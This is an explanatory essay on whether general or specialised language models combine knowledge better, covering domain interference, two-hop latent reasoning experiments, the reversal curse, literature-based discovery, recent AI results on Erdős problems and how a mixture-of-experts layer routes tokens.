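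Interference can also appear late in training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from a single field, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Training on other fields harmed performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles. Developers may therefore have to decide which fields to combine at each stage of training, as well as how many.

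### Sixteen copies of one model

Some of the best evidence for specialised models comes from Apple. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web documents into 16 clusters by meaning. They trained one model on all of them, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on a different cluster. A router picks a copy for each new document from the document's opening. At large budgets, a single model trained on everything needed up to 50 times as much data to match the 16 copies.

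Each copy is as large as the single model, so the group has 16 times as many parameters. For a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the group stores 20.8 billion. Each request uses only one copy, so apart from the router, the group and the single model use the same amount of compute per request, but the group can store far more knowledge. It would be fairer to compare the group with a mixture of experts that has the same total number of parameters and uses the same number at a time.

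A smaller experiment in the same paper shows when it helps to split. The researchers used two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each and a network of 12.9 million parameters. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When they had half or none of their entries in common, accuracy was highest if joint training took up 20 to 40% of the computation, and collapsed as that share approached 100%. Seto and colleagues say this happened because the two books together held too much for one network. But two entirely different books contain about 0.9 bits of phone numbers per parameter, and other networks have stored 2 bits per parameter after long training, so too little training may also be a cause.

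Phone numbers are an extreme case because knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real fields share grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the tests on web text showed that learning the fields together first helped. As the total training budget grew, the best share for joint training fell, but the number of joint tokens still rose. Larger models also needed more joint training before it was worth splitting them. These tests stopped at 2.7 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a much larger model would gain.

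### A general model beats a biology specialist

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues directly for general models. It describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time, that handles images, text and more than 100 kinds of scientific task. The laboratory compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, against 39.24 for the specialised model.

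The largest gaps were on two protein tasks. The general model scored 78.14 on Protein-Fluorescence, where the specialist scored 2.57, and 72.70 on Protein-FunctionEC, where the specialist scored 19.79. The score of 2.57 suggests that the specialist barely learned the fluorescence task, so that gap is a poor guide to how well a better specialist would do. The two protein tasks account for almost half of the difference between the averages. The median difference was 7.3 points, and the specialist scored higher on four tasks, including sorting RNA into families, where it led by 63.09 to 34.50.

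The laboratory credits the general model's greater size and stronger general reasoning, but it also rewrote the biological data as more fluent text. The report describes other ways it prepared scientific data, including wording the same instruction in dozens of ways and giving worked reasoning instead of bare answers. Because model size, general training and the form of the data all changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

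In the same report, two general models did far worse than the specialist on the same biology tasks. Kimi-K2.5, which also has 1 trillion parameters, scored 10.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2. Size and breadth were therefore not enough by themselves. The biological training data apparently mattered a great deal, and developers can train either kind of model on such data.

The laboratory also found that fields can interfere with each other, and warns that simply mixing scientific and general data can cause "negative transfer" and confused reasoning. To reduce this, it put different instructions at the start of scientific and general training examples, so that the model could treat them as separate contexts. Its general model therefore keeps the fields partly separate, even though they share parameters.

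### A model that knows only beams

Leitão Filho and colleagues go to the other extreme and propose a "monotropic" model, which devotes all of its capacity to one field, is trained only on verified data and is deliberately incompetent at everything else. They take the word from a theory of autism in which a person's attention concentrates on a few interests. They argue that such a model would be more reliable, because its training data would contain no errors from the open web, and that its failures outside its field would be easy to notice.

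Their example, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters and analyses how shafts in machines bend and wear under load. They trained it on 60,000 artificial problems in Portuguese, each with a solution from a numerical solver. On 6,000 further problems, all of its answers had the right structure and passed an automatic check of their numbers. Its perplexity was about 1.08, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a very high probability, but much of each answer is standard program code, which is easy to predict. On the hardest problems it stopped at the right point only 85% of the time.

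When asked about history or literature, the model repeated itself and produced no coherent answer. A user would notice this more easily than a plausible mistake, but the proposal calls for an explicit refusal. Verified data is also available to general models, since a developer could add the same 60,000 problems to the model's training or let it run the solver.

The test shows that a very small network can learn this one task, but not that excluding other fields improved it. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer checked whether the answers met professional standards. Leitão Filho and colleagues expect a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on structural mechanics to beat a 100-billion-parameter general model in that field, but they have not tested this. They also did not fine-tune a general model of similar size on the same problems. They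 call this comparison a priority because it would separate the effect of specialising from that of good data.

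## Whether a model joins facts it learned apart

A network trained on ten fields holds all 45 pairs of fields in one set of parameters, but this is only useful if the network can combine what it has stored. Researchers test this with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another. To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", the model has to recall that Steven Spielberg directed the film and then recall when he was born. Researchers call the linking item, here Spielberg, the bridge.

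A model can write out these steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. If it answers immediately, any joining has to happen inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. Latent reasoning is the better test of whether storing two facts in one network is enough for the model to join them.

Real facts make the test hard to interpret, because a model may simply remember a sentence that gives the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts.

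### Russ, Hay and Showing

The researchers made up 693 sets of three names, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. The researchers worded each question and answer in 30 ways, which gave (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

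The researchers fine-tuned four models on these examples: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Suppose Russ is in the test group. A fine-tuned model can output that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in Showing. If a user asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born and tells the model to work step by step, it outputs that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. If the user asks for only the city, the model does no better than chance.

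All four models showed this pattern, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini when writing out its steps. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability given to the correct city, which was about the same as for cities taken at random from other test questions.

The models had plenty of practice with the format, since the training data included 13,500 two-hop questions with direct answers. But a model can memorise those answers without learning a method that works for questions about other people.

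### Putting the facts in the right order

One possible explanation is that the facts are stored in layers that come in the wrong order. A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. If an early layer stores Hay's birthplace and a later one stores Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay as the spouse only after passing the layer where it could have looked up her birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models would have answered about half of the questions correctly.

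Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training only the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, which put every pair in the right order. The model still performed at about chance level.

They then tried to make the network work out the bridge by adding a penalty during training whenever the internal state a third of the way through the network did not point to the spouse. The network learned to do this for the people in its two-hop training questions, but not for new people, and its answers did not improve.

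### When the facts did meet

Llama could answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts were in the prompt, even when facts about ten other couples were mixed in. It also answered some correctly when the two facts had always appeared together in the same training document, but it may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing because the names were close together. When the researchers put facts about three other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell, and with ten other couples it was no better than chance.

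The best evidence that models can join separate facts comes from an experiment that paired an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that a fictional woman named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes the programming language Scala best, then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, which the model could have learned only in pre-training, and no document had ever linked him to her.

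Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing anything out. If it had always joined the facts it knew, it would have answered around 65%, so it joined them less than a third of the time. Llama can therefore join facts it learned apart, but unreliably.

### Why the second step fails

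Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the model represents the name that links the two facts. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the output of the first step to serve as the input of the second, and the two representations may not match. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads "Hay" as ordinary text.

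In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a similar explanation in a small eight-layer network. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 items, along with two-hop questions that left out 5% of the facts. Those facts appeared in training only as single facts.

The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact was one of the 5%, the network almost always failed, however long it trained.

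The cause seems to be that the two kinds of question require different layers to look up the same fact. When the network answers a single question, such as where Hay was born, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Hay first, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace. They have never learned to do this for a fact that appeared only in single questions.

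One remedy is to run the text through the same layers twice, so that the layers that found Hay can also look up where she was born. In a network built this way, accuracy on the questions that had been answered poorly rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 5%, and to 84% when both were. On facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. These were small networks trained for the purpose, so the gain might differ in a large general model.

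In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied what a model needs to see in pre-training to combine facts. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. For some people, the pre-training text also included statements that combined facts, such as giving the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. The rest appeared only in ordinary biographies.

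With the best mixture of training text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group, but only about 1% of those about people in the second group, even though it could recall most of the single facts about them. Making the model up to six times larger did not help in a test without the combined statements. The model also answered only about 1% of three-hop questions correctly for both groups, which suggests that it had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

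This is a problem for the argument that a general model will connect distant fields. Text often combines facts that people already know to be related, so a model gets practice in joining those facts. If nobody has noticed a useful link between two fields, it is unlikely to appear in any training document. But the networks in these experiments were small, with at most 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the long, varied documents used to train larger models could provide enough practice by themselves.

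### Teaching a fact so that the model can use it

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) thinks that the models can reason well enough and that the problem is how fine-tuning stores new facts. Shi taught three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changes to facts they already knew, such as a person's new citizenship. A model that learns someone has become a citizen of Japan should also be able to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% for the original facts.

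To find the cause, Shi replaced only the network's internal state for "that person's country" with its state for the word "Japan". In one version of the test, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to about 55%, from between 21 and 28% depending on how it had learned the fact. The second step evidently worked once it had the right input.

Shi then added this goal to the training. Let h be the model's internal state after it reads "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and let e be the original model's state after it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The added loss is

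‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The loss is 0 if the two states are identical. In Qwen2.5, a typical value for the test questions was 0.70 before the model learned the new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the value to 0.79, although the model could now state the new fact correctly. With the added loss, the value fell to 0.16, and accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 30% to 71%.

A second added term helps the model retain facts about other people. Of the questions about the same kind of fact that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly before fine-tuning, it could still answer 42% after ordinary fine-tuning and 66% after fine-tuning with both terms.

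The method also helped with invented people and real facts, as in the Scala example. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with Shi's method, compared with 67% when the question named the real item directly. Accuracy was at most 22% with the penalties that Balesni and colleagues had tried.

These results suggest that developers could make separately learned facts much easier to join. However, the bridge must be something the model already knows, such as Japan, so the method does not solve the case of Russ and Hay, where everything is new. Shi tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens.

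### What newer models can do

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models more recent than those in the 2024 experiments, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, and switched off their written reasoning. They made chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata and used only chains where the model knew every fact. In another version, they put the facts in the prompt, replaced the real names with invented ones, and mixed in 16 other chains.

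The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models joined two facts every time when both were in the prompt, and 37 to 64% of the time when both had to come from memory. When they had to recall and join four facts, they were right at most 12% of the time.

This is much better than chance, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 result, because Detkov and colleagues used real facts. They removed chains where Wikidata linked the first item directly to the answer, but a model could still have read about both in the same document. Models may therefore join facts they learned apart less often than this result suggests.

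How often a model joins two facts also depends on the kind of item that links them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions where the first item and the answer might have appeared together in training. The best models tested joined the facts 80% of the time when the linking item was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Countries appear in many contexts in training data, which may make them easier to use as a link.

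Researchers also disagree about how models answer the questions they get right. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that a model could work through the facts one at a time or recall the combined relation, stored as a single fact.

Joining facts in the prompt takes a lot of training too. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a seven-sentence puzzle about three people's years of birth. The best models were right only about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that difference disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested join two facts in a prompt easily, but have trouble when the prompt describes a network of 50 to 60 points. The three main models could name a neighbour of a given point almost every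 time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time.

One of their results favours general models. The three models were right 4 to 29% of the time when the prompt gave six facts under invented names, and 2 to 6% of the time from memory alone. When the prompt gave the same facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy rose to between 36 and 71%. Broad knowledge may therefore still be useful when a system can look up documents, although real names also make it easier to guess.

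### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can also fail to use a single fact when asked about it in reverse. A model that learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) reports that it affects models of every size.

To test for the reversal curse, researchers train a model on a relation in one direction and ask about it in the other. The answer to the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a statement that follows. "Alice is Bob's mother" implies that Bob is Alice's child, but not that Bob is Alice's mother.

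A likely cause is that most language models learn to predict text from left to right. According to *DiffER* (2026), the parts of the network that store facts work like a one-way index, where the first name leads to the second but not the reverse. This could matter for a general model whenever two fields describe the same fact in opposite orders. For example, pharmacology texts might go from a drug to the diseases it treats, while a doctor starts with the disease.

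Researchers can now reduce the problem but have not removed it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters, and its success rate on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 50%. Another approach is to use diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. These seem less prone to the reversal curse but not immune to it, and *DiffER* proposes a way to fix it in them.

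### Written reasoning and retrieval

For most users, models' failure to answer two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning matters less than these experiments might suggest, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written "Hay", it can recall where Hay was born as if it had been asked that directly. Writing out the reasoning helps less with a reversed fact, because the model has to recall the fact before it can write it down. Retrieval can help in that case, since a search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" will find a sentence about her son whichever name comes first.

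Retrieval can also find the two facts that a question needs and leave out the rest. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 500 facts about drugs and 19 two-hop questions, such as how strongly a drug acts if it blocks two particular proteins. The model got none right without the facts, 6 with all 500 in its prompt, and 15 when a retrieval system supplied only the relevant ones. The test is very small, and the paper promotes its own retrieval system, but the result fits the finding that unrelated text makes facts harder to join.

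If models join facts mainly by writing them out, the facts do not have to come from the same network. One specialised system could supply the name of Russ's spouse, and another could use that name to find the city. The general model's advantage would then be mostly practical, because it can do both steps without a router having to choose the right specialist first.

A two-hop question also specifies which facts to combine. Someone looking for an unexpected link between pharmacology and synthetic chemistry doesn't know which facts to ask about. A general model may have learned both facts needed for a discovery but never write them down together unless something prompts it to consider the pair. The essayist Gwern has proposed a background search to provide such prompts.

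## Discoveries that join distant fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose blood vessels narrow too much when their fingers or toes get cold. He based the idea on published papers rather than experiments of his own. Some papers described what fish oil does to the blood, others described what is unusual about the blood of people with Raynaud's, and the two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", because the facts were in print but nobody had put them together. A general model learns from papers on both subjects and on thousands of others, so its supporters hope it will find many more such links.

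### From fish oil to Raynaud's

Swanson's pattern connects two things, A and C, through something they share, B. In his example, A is fish oil and C is Raynaud's. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had thicker blood than normal, platelets that clumped together easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Each of these features is a B. Papers on fish oil reported that it thinned the blood, reduced clumping and made vessels less likely to constrict. If A changes B, and B contributes to C, then A might help with C. The last step is to search for papers that mention both A and C, to check whether anyone has already made the link.

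This hypothesis may be wrong. Thick blood could be a result of the disease rather than a cause, or the effect of fish oil could be too small to matter. The pattern also produces many hypotheses. If a disease has 50 known features and 50 substances affect each one, there are up to 2,500 candidate treatments, and someone has to decide which to test.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a test of this one. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the cold no longer set off an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with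 one of nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

These groups are very small, and EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* describes the evidence for supplements such as fish oil as preliminary. Swanson's guess was a good one, but decades later fish oil is still only a possible treatment for some patients.

### Hanson's intersections

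Swanson joined one pair of subjects. Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the number of possible pairs is a reason to learn many fields. Someone who knows N fields can look for N(N − 1)/2 intersections, so the tenth field adds nine new pairs and the hundredth adds 99. Hanson says this is why he has become more productive with age, and that most of his contributions came from applying knowledge from one field to problems in another.

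He thinks universities neglect this work. Experts use one version of their subject among themselves and show outsiders a simpler one. People in a second field will not accept the expert version if it differs from the one they know. Organisers of a conference on two fields usually invite the most prestigious people from each and leave out specialists in the overlap.

Hanson concludes that beliefs in different fields contradict each other, and that language models could find these contradictions. A model would take two distant fields, check its information about them for conflicts, replace the conflicting views with a consistent one, and repeat this with the improved views. He expects many obstacles and admits that models may not yet reason well enough.

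A model that knows 1,000 fields has 499,500 pairs of fields to examine. If only one pair in 10,000 leads to something new, the model will still make about 50 discoveries. Hanson cites his own career as evidence that enough pairs yield discoveries to make the search worthwhile. A commenter under the post asked for a concrete example, and another predicted that academics would resist any correction from outside their field, even if a model supplied it.

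### Ho's polymathic models

Hanson would use models that already exist, while Shirley Ho, who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI, wants to build a different kind. In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), she argues that scientific literature is not enough to learn from, because much of what scientists know about nature is in measurements from telescopes, sensors and medical scanners, or in simulation output. Her example is Newton's laws, which describe both a falling apple and an orbiting planet. She wants a model that could learn from both kinds of observation and work out the equations they share.

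Ho's evidence so far comes mostly from fluids. In small and medium-sized tests, models first trained on simulations of biological fluids or oceans became better at predicting flows in other settings, such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. She also points to a model of more than 200 million stars, galaxies and other objects, trained on 39 types of observation. Astronomers can use it to sharpen poor images.

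Both results are improvements in prediction, and neither is a previously unknown link between fields. The astronomy model covers a single science, and the different fluids obey closely related equations. The fluid result is also hard to generalise, because the separate study of fluid networks discussed earlier found that models trained on one dataset did best on that dataset when compute was equal.

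Ho acknowledges that researchers have no rigorous way to measure how much a model's knowledge of one discipline contributes to its knowledge of another. The most direct test she describes is to pre-train a model on field A and fine-tune it on field B, then compare it with a model trained on B alone with the same total compute. This test is expensive and covers only one pair of fields at a time.

She therefore proposes mapping which datasets improve a model's performance on which others, and comparing that map with one of the connections already in the literature. If two datasets improved performance on each other but no papers connected them, they might point to a relationship nobody had noticed. This method would search for Swanson's kind of link, starting from measurements instead of papers.

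### The price of looking

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that know so much had not made a major discovery by connecting what they know. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* calls this a puzzle, because tens of millions of people had used the models seriously and there should have been at least a few examples. One possible answer is that a model's parameters do not change as it works, so it can't build on its own thoughts as a researcher does. Another is that a model does nothing until someone gives it a task. People, by contrast, sometimes have ideas about subjects they were not thinking about, and Gwern suspects that the brain tries out combinations of memories in the background.

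A developer could imitate this with a loop. A program picks two facts or concepts at random from a store and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the answer for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good answers to the store, where it can combine them with others. Gwern offers the loop as an illustration of what might be missing and does not claim to know that the brain works this way.

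Almost all the combinations would be useless, so the search would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper limit, based on human thought, is 20 times the ordinary cost of using a model. Few customers would pay this "daydreaming tax" for an occasional insight. Restricting the search to subjects they care about would be hard, because the most distant connections may be the most valuable.

A collection of 100,000 concepts contains about 5 billion pairs. If the model writes 1,000 tokens about each pair and output costs $4.25 per million tokens, searching all the pairs produces 5 trillion tokens and costs about $21 million. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts, searching ten times as many concepts costs a hundred times as much.

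| Concepts | Pairs | Cost of writing about every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | about $210,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | about $21 million |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | about $2.1 billion |

Searching groups of three would cost far more, around $700 billion, because the same 100,000 concepts make about 167 trillion of them. Gwern thinks searching them directly may be unnecessary, since a useful pair becomes a new entry in the store and can then combine with a third concept.

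An individual user would not spend $21 million on a search like this, but a large AI company could easily afford it. The harder problem is deciding which of the 5 billion answers are any good. Suppose that one pair in a million contains a valuable link, so there are 5,000 to find. If the second model accepts 90% of these and one in every 1,000 bad ideas, it passes on 4,500 good ideas and about 5 million bad ones. If an expert needs an hour to check each idea, the checking takes roughly 2,500 working years and, at $100 an hour, costs more than 20 times as much as the search.

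If the second model approved only one bad idea in a million, almost half the ideas it approved would be good, and an expert could check them all in about five years. Making that model more accurate would therefore help much more than making the search cheaper. But an hour per idea is optimistic for medicine, where testing Swanson's idea took 32 patients and 17 weeks.

### Sixty-eight problems

Results are easiest to check in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof written in a programming language called Lean. This is one reason the best evidence about discoveries by general models comes from mathematics, particularly from problems posed by Paul Erdős. He posed hundreds of problems, which vary greatly in difficulty.

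In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems, did not know about. This was still useful, because the relevant papers can be scattered and use different terms for the same thing. People miss links of the kind Swanson found for the same reasons.

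Bloom later helped to design a more careful test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. They gave each of five general models one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and accepted only proofs or disproofs that passed a check in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

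Astra brought its total to five solved problems in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts, as it would in Gwern's search. The score may understate the model's ability, because the model could find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

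The number solved has since risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page run by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test. Many of those solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month.

All five models in the official test cover many fields, but four of them solved nothing, so breadth was not enough. Easy access to more literature may not help much either. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but in an earlier test on other open conjectures, this library had made no difference to accuracy.

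The test also leaves out finding the right question, the part of discovery that matters most to Hanson and Gwern, because the models only had to answer questions Erdős had already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover what his key intermediate results should say than to prove them.

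### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It claims complete solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro plan, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost $100 to $1,000.

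About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person must check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results.

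A valid proof can also be very hard to learn from. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it or almost any of the other manuscripts. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for much of her career, complained that the manuscript mentions a lot of earlier work without explaining how it helps. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

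Problems with checking continued through October. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and supplied a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version still solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

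The unreadable proofs make the claim about breadth especially hard to assess. To tell whether a proof depends on a link between distant fields, someone has to understand where its ideas come from. Until mathematicians have traced the ideas in more of the 372 results, the count shows how productive the model is but not how many new connections it has made.

### Who supplied the link

Among the few results that mathematicians have examined closely, the clearest example of a method crossing between fields comes from the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side form five. For large numbers of points, mathematicians believed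 that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model's arrangement gains roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which would compound to 2.7 times as many after 100 doublings. The Decoder explains that the tools came from algebraic number theory, not geometry. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Model Yields Polynomial Gain on Unit Distance Pairs* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was evaluating, not one designed for the problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Litt calling the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

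The model seems to have supplied this link, and it took an existing connection between the two fields much further than anyone else had. Erdős's own grid already relied on number theory, because the number of times a distance occurs in a grid depends on how many ways one can write a number as the sum of two squares. Bloom judged that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than mathematicians had suspected, and that the theory required can be very deep.

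The first problem in the FrontierMath Erdős set is another example, though a person supplied part of the link. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing suitable sets from matrices, which are tables of numbers. Bloom then reinterpreted the proof in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this view more natural. Matrices are a standard tool in many areas of mathematics, though, so this link covers a much shorter distance than the one between number theory and geometry.

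In another case, OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. According to the company, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had known for decades that the statement about waves would imply the one about needles, so the model did not discover the connection. If the proof is correct, though, it is a major discovery that joins two subjects.

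It can be hard to tell what a model contributed, because a model trained on most of the literature can easily repeat a link that someone else has made, and the user may not recognise it. In August OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

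### Breadth or ability

Some of these discoveries do not seem to need breadth. Problem 74 in the Erdős set is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In the networks it considers, two colours are almost enough for every finite part. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three are enough if the finite parts are close enough to two-colourable. The argument is elementary, and Astra found a solution in all six of its attempts, once for only $47. Experts may have missed it because they expected the opposite answer. A model can avoid this by trying both to prove and to disprove a statement.

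The unit distance result is better evidence for breadth, because someone who knew only geometry would probably not have found it. But both fields it joins are parts of mathematics, so a specialised system trained on all of mathematics would know them too, without learning any medicine, chemistry or law. Such a system might still lose something by leaving out other subjects. For example, practice at programming might help a model organise a long proof, but this would be transfer of a general skill, not a link between distant facts.

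None of these discoveries came with a controlled comparison against a model trained only on mathematics. For a fair comparison, the mathematics model would need enough ordinary language to understand the problems. The test would also need many problems, because even Astra solved only 3% of the Erdős set within the official budget.

Links like Swanson's would need a different test, because most of the work is choosing which two subjects to connect. Researchers could train a general model on papers published before a certain date, let it propose connections without specifying the subjects, and count how many of them scientists later confirmed. They could then run the same test on several specialised models that exchange messages, using the same total budget. The specialists might do well if they could identify useful questions to send one another. Otherwise, the general model would have an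 advantage that better routing could not easily remove.

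## Specialised parts inside one model

The parts of a mixture of experts, such as DeepSeek's larger model, sit in a single network and pass numbers to each other, whereas separate specialised models working together on a problem have to send messages in words. Whether the parts really are specialists depends on how the network divides the work among them and what each part learns from it.

### How a mixture of experts works

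In each layer of a language model, attention first brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. This router chooses again at every layer, unlike a router that chooses between whole models.

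The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router holds one row of numbers for each expert and multiplies each row by x to get a score, sᵢ. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = e^sᵢ / (sum of e^sⱼ over the K chosen experts)

Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, Eᵢ(x), in proportion to the weights:

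y = sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the K chosen experts

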